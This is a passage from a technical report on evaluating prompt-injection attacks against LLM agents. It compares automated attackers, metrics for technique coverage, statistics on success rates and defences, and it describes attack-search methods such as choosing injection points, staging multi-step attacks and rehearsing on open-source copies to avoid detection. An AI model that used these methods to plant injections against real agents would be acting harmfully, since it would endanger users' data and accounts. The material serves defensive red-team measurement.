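lowest survival rate among the techniques tested ≥ lowest survival rate among all techniques

The two sides are equal only if the tests include the target's weakest point. Leaving out techniques can therefore make a target look safer than it is, but never less safe.

### How quickly the candidates multiply

No team can try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that there are about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens. They argue that the attacks that work use a much smaller number of recurring constructions, and they organise these into a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It has six classes, and the techniques in each class change one part of the planted text:

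- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily a reader or filter can make it out
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it describes
- the form of response it asks for

AutoPI uses a version that divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Its sweep targets one sub-technique at a time, but real attacks usually combine several. The typical template in public datasets uses three techniques from two classes. The table shows how many attempts it would take to try every combination once on a single scenario, and what they would cost at the earlier figure of $3.32 per 100-step run.

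| Sub-techniques per attack | Combinations | Cost of trying each once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | $440 |
| 2 | 8,646 | $28,700 |
| 3 | 374,660 | $1.2 million |

Using six sub-techniques per attack gives more than six billion combinations, and other choices multiply that total. If the planted text could go in any of five places and serve any of six goals, the 132 single sub-techniques alone would become 3,960 candidates.

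A search that only edits a known attack avoids this growth, but it tends to find attacks similar to the original. When AutoPI rewrote AgentDojo's attack, 99% of its successes kept at least one of that attack's techniques. The rewrites succeeded with 20 techniques within the first 100 attempts per scenario and with no new ones after that. The full sweep had succeeded with 24 by attempt 100 and 31 by attempt 529.

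### Measuring technique coverage

Technique coverage is the share of known techniques that produced at least one success:

technique coverage = (techniques with at least one success) ÷ (all techniques on the list)

The table shows Damianakis and Psounis's results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. They come from each attacker's longest run, so the two trained attackers have higher success rates than in the equal-cost comparison. The last column gives the average number of techniques in random samples of 98 successes.

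| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep without rewrites | 24.4% | 26 | 54 | 21.3 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 87.4% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three suites) | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |

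Climbing the Hill broke twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but succeeded with ten fewer techniques. AutoPI's two main strategies differ in the same way. Both used the same software and models and made 529 attempts per scenario, but the seed strategy broke more scenarios while the sweep covered 11 more techniques.

A technique that never succeeded in one search may still work against the target. The full sweep never succeeded with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal, but other attackers did. Together with the 31 techniques that worked in the sweep, this means all 34 on the list worked against this target for at least one attacker. Each gap in the table therefore reflects a limit of the search. A team that runs only one attacker can't make this comparison and could easily mistake such a gap for a strength of the target.

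### How far to trust these figures

AutoPI has an advantage because it uses PIAtlas both to write its attacks and to count its techniques. Damianakis and Psounis reduce this advantage by having a model label every attacker's successes from the text alone, without information about which attacker wrote it or which technique was requested. The label matched the requested sub-technique in only 73% of the sweep's labelled successes. But an attack that fits no entry in PIAtlas still earns no credit, and another taxonomy would produce different scores.

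The labels contain errors. Three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each text, and a technique counts if at least two report it. Judged against reference labels that one of the authors helped settle, about 11% of the sub-techniques reported by a single call were wrong, and a call missed about 13% of those present. Voting should remove some of these errors, but one wrong label can still add a technique to an attacker's total, so a cautious team could require two different successes before counting a technique as covered. The provider's safety filter also blocked enough calls to exclude 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, which may slightly lower their coverage.

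Coverage also tends to rise with the number of successes, so the raw totals favour PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, which both had more successes than the full sweep. Comparing equal samples of 98 successes removes this advantage, but it also narrows the sweep's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. Many of the sweep's extra techniques worked only a few times, so a small sample often misses them. AutoPI's two strategies still differ widely, at 22.9 and 14.9 techniques, which is the best evidence here that search strategy affects coverage.

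As a check that doesn't use PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis hid the attacker's goal in each text and compared the texts with embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. In the equal samples, the average distance between two attacks under one model was 0.47 for AutoPI's sweep and 0.45 for PIMiner, and both samples were as varied as 9.7 completely different attacks. Under a second model, the equivalent number of different attacks was 13.9 for PIMiner and at most 11.8 for the sweep.

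About a quarter of the sweep's successes use the same fixed seed text, which makes them look less varied. Among scenarios the seed didn't break, the sweep's successes were more varied than PIMiner's with both embedding models, and its lead in techniques grew, with 26.0 against PIMiner's 20.8.

PIMiner clearly covered more techniques than the sweep on IPI Arena. Samples of eight successful attacks contained an average of 16.9 distinct techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for the sweep. Each PIMiner attack there combined about five techniques, compared with fewer than two for AutoPI. Combining techniques raises the count in a small sample, but the success of a combined attack doesn't show which of its techniques were necessary.

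The results against Claude Haiku 5.5 are too sparse to rank the attackers. AutoPI's sweep covered nine techniques and Climbing the Hill covered seven, but AutoPI's sweep broke only six scenarios, four of them with the fixed seed.

### Counting consequences and places

Technique coverage leaves out what the attack achieves and where the injected text appears. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) includes both by counting each combination of consequence, injection method and location as one vulnerability, however many attacks exploit it.

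ASPIRE, their attack system, keeps a map of how planted text could travel through the agent to a harmful action, and updates it after each attempt. In each of eight rounds, one model proposes up to eight tests of new possibilities and another proposes up to eight that repair or extend promising ones, so a run has at most 128 attempts. The researchers also tried each model alone.

| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
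|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploration only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that looked only at success rates would prefer exploitation to exploration and find less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Success rate and the number of unique vulnerabilities can also rank defences differently. PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate more than MELON did, but MELON removed more unique vulnerabilities (18.8% versus 12.5%).

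ASPIRE's success rates are not comparable with those of most other attackers, because it also writes the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups, which invites the agent to act on a planted calendar entry. Other attack methods, using the benchmarks' fixed requests, succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against the same target, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A high count of vulnerabilities also doesn't imply broad coverage of techniques. ASPIRE's successes against the undefended agent involved 43 consequences but only six injection methods.

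### What studies usually hold fixed

Even a test that tried every attack technique would cover only the conditions it was run under. AutoPI takes the injection point and the goal from the benchmark, and GPT-Red's attacker normally receives both as well. The table lists the choices that studies with limited budgets most often hold fixed.

| Held fixed | Usual setting | Attacks left out | Cost of testing them |
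|---|---|---|---|
| Injection point | One place chosen in advance | Attacks through other text the agent reads | Extra runs to find and prepare each place |
| Attacker's goal | Supplied with the scenario | Harm that nobody thought to list | Another search for each goal |
| Exposures | One planted text | Attacks split into harmless-looking pieces | Longer runs and more combinations of text |
| Sessions | One | Text that the agent stores and acts on later | At least one more run per attempt |
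| Task length | A few steps | Weaknesses that appear only after a long history | A cost that grows faster than the task |

ASPIRE varies the first two but uses the environments from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so it says little about the last row.

### What it costs to search for the injection point

Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, show what is involved in freeing one of these choices. Their system attacks web agents on working copies of a code repository, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database, and it chooses where to put the text:

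1. It runs the user's task without an attack and records which parts of each page the agent uses.
2. A model ranks those parts by how visible they are to the agent and how easily an outsider could edit them.
3. The agent carries out the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, which shows what steps the attack must cause.
4. A second agent, acting as an outside user, puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place. The target then repeats the user's task to show where the placeholder appears in its input.
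5. An attacker model refines the text by testing it on that single input, without running the whole task.
6. The system plants the finished text and runs the task from the beginning. If the agent ignores the text, the attacker rewrites it. If the text doesn't appear or is cut short, the system tries the next place.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 need four agent runs before the first full attempt, and each additional place needs two more. Testing five attacks in each of three places would take 23 runs instead of 15. At the price of the 100-step run, the eight extra runs would cost up to $27 for one goal. Step 5 offsets some of that cost by rejecting weak candidates with single model calls.

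One successful search took about 15 minutes. Running the target and preparing the websites each took about five, while ranking the places took only five seconds. Most of the time therefore goes to the extra runs and resets, and restoring saved states faster would shorten the search.

Syros and colleagues found 44 attacks that achieved their goals. Attacks worked best in comments and replies, because any user can add them and the agent reads them. Attacks in new forum posts mostly failed because other posts pushed them out of view before the agent arrived. A campaign that used only new posts might have made the agent look much safer.

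The system also did better than simpler ways of choosing where to put the attack text, although the comparison is limited. The researchers tried to make the target agent add an unauthorised collaborator to a repository, with five runs per method and no retries. Refined text in the ranked place worked in two runs, while text in a random part of the page or in an issue title never worked. But the second agent usually couldn't edit the random part, and the attack text was too long for the title, so these failures don't show that the target agent would resist text placed there. Most of the tests also used GPT-4o, an old model.

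### Why late effects are hard to find by trial

Some attacks do their harm only after the agent has completed many steps. If an attack needs m actions and the agent carries out each with probability q, the attack succeeds with probability q^m. With q = 0.8, an attack that needs three actions works about half the time. One that needs 20 works about 1% of the time, so it takes almost 90 attempts on average to get one success, and each attempt is also longer.

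A result of "failed" doesn't show how far the attack got. Suppose an attack uses three planted texts, and only one of 132 sub-techniques works for each. An attacker that sees only the final result may have to try all 132³ combinations, or about 2.3 million. If it can also see when each text has worked, it can find the right sub-technique for one text at a time, in at most 396 attempts.

Syros and colleagues report a case of this kind, in which text on the classified-ads site had to make the agent open a separate database and delete a table. In all five runs, the agent adopted the attacker's goal on the first try but didn't complete it. The first full success came on the third try, and the second success came on the sixth. With a budget of two tries per run, they would have recorded no full successes.

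ASPIRE's results support the same conclusion. On AgentDojo, its successful attacks used 25 of the 27 tools that can cause harm. On AgentDyn, they used only 27 of 63, even though the planted text had succeeded from every available place in both benchmarks. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that more of AgentDyn's harmful tools need several earlier steps. AgentDyn also has more than twice as many harmful tools, so the search may simply have had too few attempts for each one.

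Intermediate results make the search easier. He et al. record whether the agent retrieved the text, planned the harmful action, called the tool and caused the effect. A team can also save the run after the first stage works and search for the second stage from there. If each of three stages works once in 30 attempts, finding a working text for each stage separately takes about 90 attempts on average, compared with 27,000 for finding all three at once. The team must then test the complete attack from the beginning, because an outsider can't supply the later texts during a run unless the agent happens to read them at the right time.

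Partial progress can still mislead. In four of five runs of another test by Syros and colleagues, the agent adopted the goal of adding a hostile webhook that would send repository data to the attacker, but it never completed the long form required to add the webhook.

### Reserving attempts for untried attacks

A search that follows success will not return to neglected techniques by itself, so the team should set attempts aside for them before the campaign begins. He and colleagues give exploration half of each round. They didn't compare other shares, and a team with a few well-known weaknesses to measure might reserve less. A 20% reserve could work as follows:

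1. List the techniques, injection points and goals that an outsider could use. Mark each combination as untested, failed, partly successful or successful, and keep the map up to date.
2. Fix the size of the reserve, and don't let the main search use it.
3. Spread the reserved attempts so that every pair of options appears at least once, such as each technique with each goal.
4. Have the attacker write each candidate from the technique's definition, without seeing earlier successes. Use a random order, because techniques at the end of a fixed list get fewer tries when the search stops at its first success.
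5. Record how far each failed attempt got. If the agent never read the text, the combination is still untested.
6. Pass any success or promising partial result to the main search, which can rewrite and confirm it.
7. Keep a few attempts for ideas that are not on the list. ASPIRE's instructions reserve one exploratory test per round for a new kind of consequence.

Covering every pair takes far fewer attempts than covering every combination. Thirty-four techniques, six goals and five injection points make 1,020 combinations. A team can cover every pair in 204 attempts by trying each technique with each goal once and rotating the injection point. This costs about $680 for the 100-step run.

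One pass gives each technique six attempts. If a technique works once in 30 attempts on average, one pass has an 18% chance of finding it. Five passes, each with new wording, raise the chance to 64%. A 20% reserve from a budget of 6,000 attempts leaves 1,200 for this work. Five passes would use 1,020 of them, and the remaining 180 could cover about 90 attacks that span two sessions.

The reserve may take very few attempts away from the main search. With 300 scenarios, half easy and half hard as in the earlier example, a cap of 20 attempts each and a stop at the first success, the main search would use about 4,300 of the 6,000 attempts. The remaining 1,700 would more than cover the reserve. If nearly all the scenarios were hard, few searches would stop early, and the team would have to lower the cap to about 16 attempts per scenario to leave enough for the reserve.

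## Reporting the budget and reading a low success rate

Most campaigns end with a success rate, and its meaning depends on how hard the attacker tried. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives three results for the same model, and a reader couldn't predict the other two from any one of them. With 15 attacks from a fixed collection, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. With 200 attempts per scenario, an automated attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (33%). In a browser with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios all failed.

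### What a report has to state

To interpret a success rate, or compare it with another, a reader needs to know:

- How many attempts each scenario received, as well as the cap. When AutoPI swept IPI Arena, the model that wrote the attacks declined some goals. Damianakis and Psounis report that unbroken scenarios therefore got 378 rollouts on average instead of 529.
- What counts as an attempt. GPT-Red can query the target repeatedly before it submits an attack, so a rate per submitted attack leaves out the practice runs. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem in one test by plotting success against the number of target calls.
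- The total compute and money, with target calls listed separately so that readers can apply their own prices.
- Whether those totals include training. Wang and colleagues describe PIMiner as needing about ten queries per scenario, but that applies only once it has a strategy library.
- The stopping rule, and whether the team fixed the budget before it saw any results.
- What the attacker knew about the scenario and could see of each run.
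- The type of environment and the exact system under test, including its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a safety classifier could pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the results describe both models together.
- How many times the team reran each attack, and with what sampling settings.

For the full sweep against Claude Haiku 5.5, a report could state in a few lines that AutoPI broke 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios (6.2%). AutoPI made up to 529 attempts per scenario and stopped at the first success, which counted as a break. It made 44,500 target calls in total and used about 12 GPU-hours, excluding API fees, with no training. The attacker knew the user's task and saw the visible record of each run. The tools were programmed simulations, and the target ran at its default settings with no added defence.

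### Reading zero successes

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to the 100-step run, at $3.32 per attempt.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $33 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $100 |
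| 100 | 3.0% | $332 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $3,320 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $9,960 |

A bound of 3% offers limited reassurance, because if p were 3%, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Tight bounds are expensive on long tasks. With the costliest agent on OSWorld 2.0, $5,000 pays for only 66 runs, and if all 66 fail, the upper bound on p is still 4.4%.

Failures spread across many scenarios support several upper bounds on the success rate. Anthropic's 1,290 failed browser attempts limit the average chance of success per attempt across those scenarios to about 0.23%. But each scenario got only ten attempts, so the chance in any one of them could still be 26%. For new scenarios of the same kind, the sample size is the 129 scenarios tested, and ten attempts might succeed in up to 2.3% of new ones. That last figure also assumes that the 129 resemble a random sample of real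 situations, but Anthropic curated them.

All these bounds apply only to further attacks from the same source, under the same conditions. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate without safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A better attacker can also succeed where an earlier one never did, as Yin and colleagues' attacker did on GPT-5.6-Terra after training on one more model.

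Adaptive attempts break the assumption of a constant p. Let h₁ be the chance that the first attempt works, h₂ the chance that the second works given what the attacker learned from the first, and so on. The probability that all n attempts fail is then:

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

A hundred failures suggest that the chances of success on those attempts add up to no more than about 3, but they don't limit the chance of success on the next attempt. The attacker may have discovered on its hundredth attempt how to get the agent to open a locked folder, which could make the next attempt very likely to work. Or it may have reworded one bad idea 100 times, in which case the failures are little evidence about other ideas.

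It is safer to treat each complete search as a single trial. If an attacker makes up to 100 adaptive attempts on each of 30 similar scenarios and breaks none, the sample size is 30, not 3,000. The upper bound is then 9.5% for the share of such scenarios that this attacker would break within 100 attempts.

### Why ASR@1 doesn't determine ASR@10

If each attempt on scenario i has an independent chance pᵢ of success, then:

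ASR@1 = average of pᵢ

ASR@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

Suppose each attempt on target A has a 5% chance of success in every scenario. On target B, each attempt has a 50% chance in a tenth of the scenarios, and attempts in the rest never succeed. ASR@1 is 5% for both targets. ASR@10 is 40% for A and 10% for B, and ASR@100 is 99% for A but still 10% for B. The shortcut 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^k assumes that all scenarios are equally hard, so it gives the highest ASR@k possible for a given ASR@1.

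The table compares this shortcut with Anthropic's results for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken if all were equally hard | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
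| Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 12 of 129 | 9 of 129 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but all of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario. In the browser, attacks succeeded four times as often on Opus 5 as on Sonnet 5, but in only two more scenarios. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know how many scenarios had a successful attack, while the rate per attempt is more useful for estimating a search's query budget.

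A team that has made n attempts on every scenario can estimate ASR@k for a smaller k without the shortcut. If c of the n attempts succeeded in a scenario, the chance that a random k of them include a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging over scenarios gives ASR@k. With 15 successes in 200 attempts, the one vulnerable computer-use scenario would have at least one success in ten attempts 55% of the time, so ASR@10 over all 14 scenarios would be about 4%. The method is valid only if the order of attempts doesn't matter and the search didn't stop at its first success.

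### Extending a curve to more attempts

Estimating the success rate for more attempts than a team has made is much riskier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

Treating every scenario as equally hard predicts 38% at ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% at 100. A better model draws each scenario's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Fitted to the first two results, it predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, which is still far too high because ten attempts per scenario provide very little information about the hardest ones.

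Extending a fitted curve is reasonable if the extra attempts would use the same process, scenarios and target. The team should test the curve first, for example by fitting it to the first 50 attempts and checking its prediction for 100. If the prediction holds, extending the curve to 200 is much safer than extending it to 2,000. The curve should also allow for scenarios where no attempt ever succeeds. This approach does not work for a search that changes method partway, as AutoPI does when it moves from its seed to the sweep and then to rewrites.

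An attack's success curve can flatten while some of the remaining scenarios are still breakable. PIMiner broke no new IPI Arena scenarios after attempt 44, but AutoPI's full sweep broke two that neither PIMiner nor Climbing the Hill had broken.

### Running the same attack again

Many successful attacks fail on replay, as the AutoRISE results showed. Replay rates should come only from fresh runs, because the run that discovered the attack may have succeeded by luck.

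Retrying also raises an unreliable attack's chance of succeeding at least once. For an attack that works in 30% of runs, that chance is 66% over three runs and 97% over ten. "Ten attempts" can mean ten different attacks or ten runs of one, so a report has to make clear which. Ten runs of one attack give only a rough estimate of its success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

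In the AutoPI experiments, the target model Qwen3.6-35B used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Reruns therefore tend to give the same result, which makes results easier to reproduce but can hide an attack that would work one time in five under ordinary sampling. Developers should test with the settings their customers use.

### The highest rate an attack could reach

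A low success rate may mean only that the agent couldn't have done what the attacker wanted. Damianakis and Psounis made 50 direct requests per scenario, and the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the attacker's goal at least once gives a ceiling. If an attacker succeeds in 30 of 100 scenarios and the ceiling is 60, it has succeeded in half of the scenarios where the agent seems able to complete the goal.

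They call this bound heuristic, and an attack could exceed it by getting around a refusal. The bound also depends on the number of runs. If the agent completes a goal in 2% of runs, 50 runs have a 64% chance of including a success, so the bound will leave out about a third of such goals. An attacker with 500 attempts could still achieve some of them.

The ceiling matters most for long tasks, where an agent can easily fail partway through the attacker's plan. If the rate is low because the agent is incompetent, a more capable next model may be easier to exploit. But measuring the ceiling is expensive. At the price of the 100-step run, 50 runs on each of 100 scenarios would cost about $16,600, so a team might use five runs per scenario and accept a rougher estimate.

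### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because developers can train a model or build a defence to stop exactly those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, attackers that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

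Damianakis and Psounis also took one successful attack from each of the 670 AgentDojo scenarios that AutoPI had broken on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed it once, unchanged, with a defence around the model. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, 8.3% of the attacks worked against ROPE, 7.7% against Progent and 2.6% against DRIFT. They describe these rates as lower bounds because the attacker could not adapt.

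The defences also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the agent had become less capable in general, so reports of a defence's attack success rate should include this loss.

### How developers state their budgets

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives the number of attempts, the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken, with and without safeguards, but its prompt injection results don't include the attacker's compute or cost. The coding attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. It had an advantage from training on the same 40 scenarios, but it was trained against earlier models rather than Opus 5, which helped the target. The 33% could therefore be too high or too low for a different attacker.

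Adding probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts, cut the number of coding scenarios with at least one successful attack from 13 to 4. For Claude Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11 with probes, even though the share of successful attempts fell slightly. The probes probably didn't make that model more vulnerable, since a few lucky attempts can change the scenario count when so few succeed.

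Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Damianakis and Psounis point out that, according to the same card, training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in. A test that covered only tool results would have missed this weakness.

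Google DeepMind also stated the number of attempts per scenario for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but OpenAI gave no absolute figure for GPT-Red's training compute. Wallace and colleagues state in the GPT-Red announcement that OpenAI's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning the models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

The models still differ on other tests. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a human red-teaming competition on several companies' models. Attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. But Anthropic also chose the attacks, favouring those that worked on many models. It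 warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable because contestants had attacked that model directly.

The AutoPI tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came from outside the companies, found low success rates, with no attacker breaking more than 6 of the 97 scenarios. The best attackers' rate on similar scenarios could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. Combining AutoPI's two main strategies raised the number of broken scenarios to 7. Attackers' budgets varied from 30 to 601 attempts per scenario, so their results are not directly comparable.

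### What real attackers can afford

Anthropic says it designed its adaptive tests to favour the attacker. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every failure. Damianakis and Psounis say their results don't set an upper limit on what other kinds of attacker could achieve.

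Detection can matter more than the price of an attempt. Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker. The chance of succeeding before being blocked is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.2%, an attacker succeeds 67% of the time if one failure in 1,000 raises an alarm, 17% if one in 100 does, and 2% if one in ten does. Better monitoring can therefore protect users even when the model stays the same.

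An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim has a much larger budget of attempts. Sending one email to 1,000 inboxes costs almost nothing, and each inbox that an agent summarises gives the attacker another attempt. More attempts raise the chance of at least one success, as they did with the 1,000 varied emails in the earlier example, but here the attempts may not be independent. If a model reliably ignores the email's text, the attack will fail in every inbox that model reads.

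Outside attackers usually get little feedback. Someone who plants text on a web page may learn that it worked only when stolen data arrives and, if it fails, may never learn why. But Wang and colleagues note that the software behind many agents is open source, so an attacker can practise on a close copy and watch every step without alerting the victim. After building its library in this way, PIMiner broke 40% of 30 AgentDojo scenarios against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about ten queries for each. A developer that expects attackers to prepare like this should count practice runs separately from attempts on the live system, because only the live attempts give it a chance to notice the attack.
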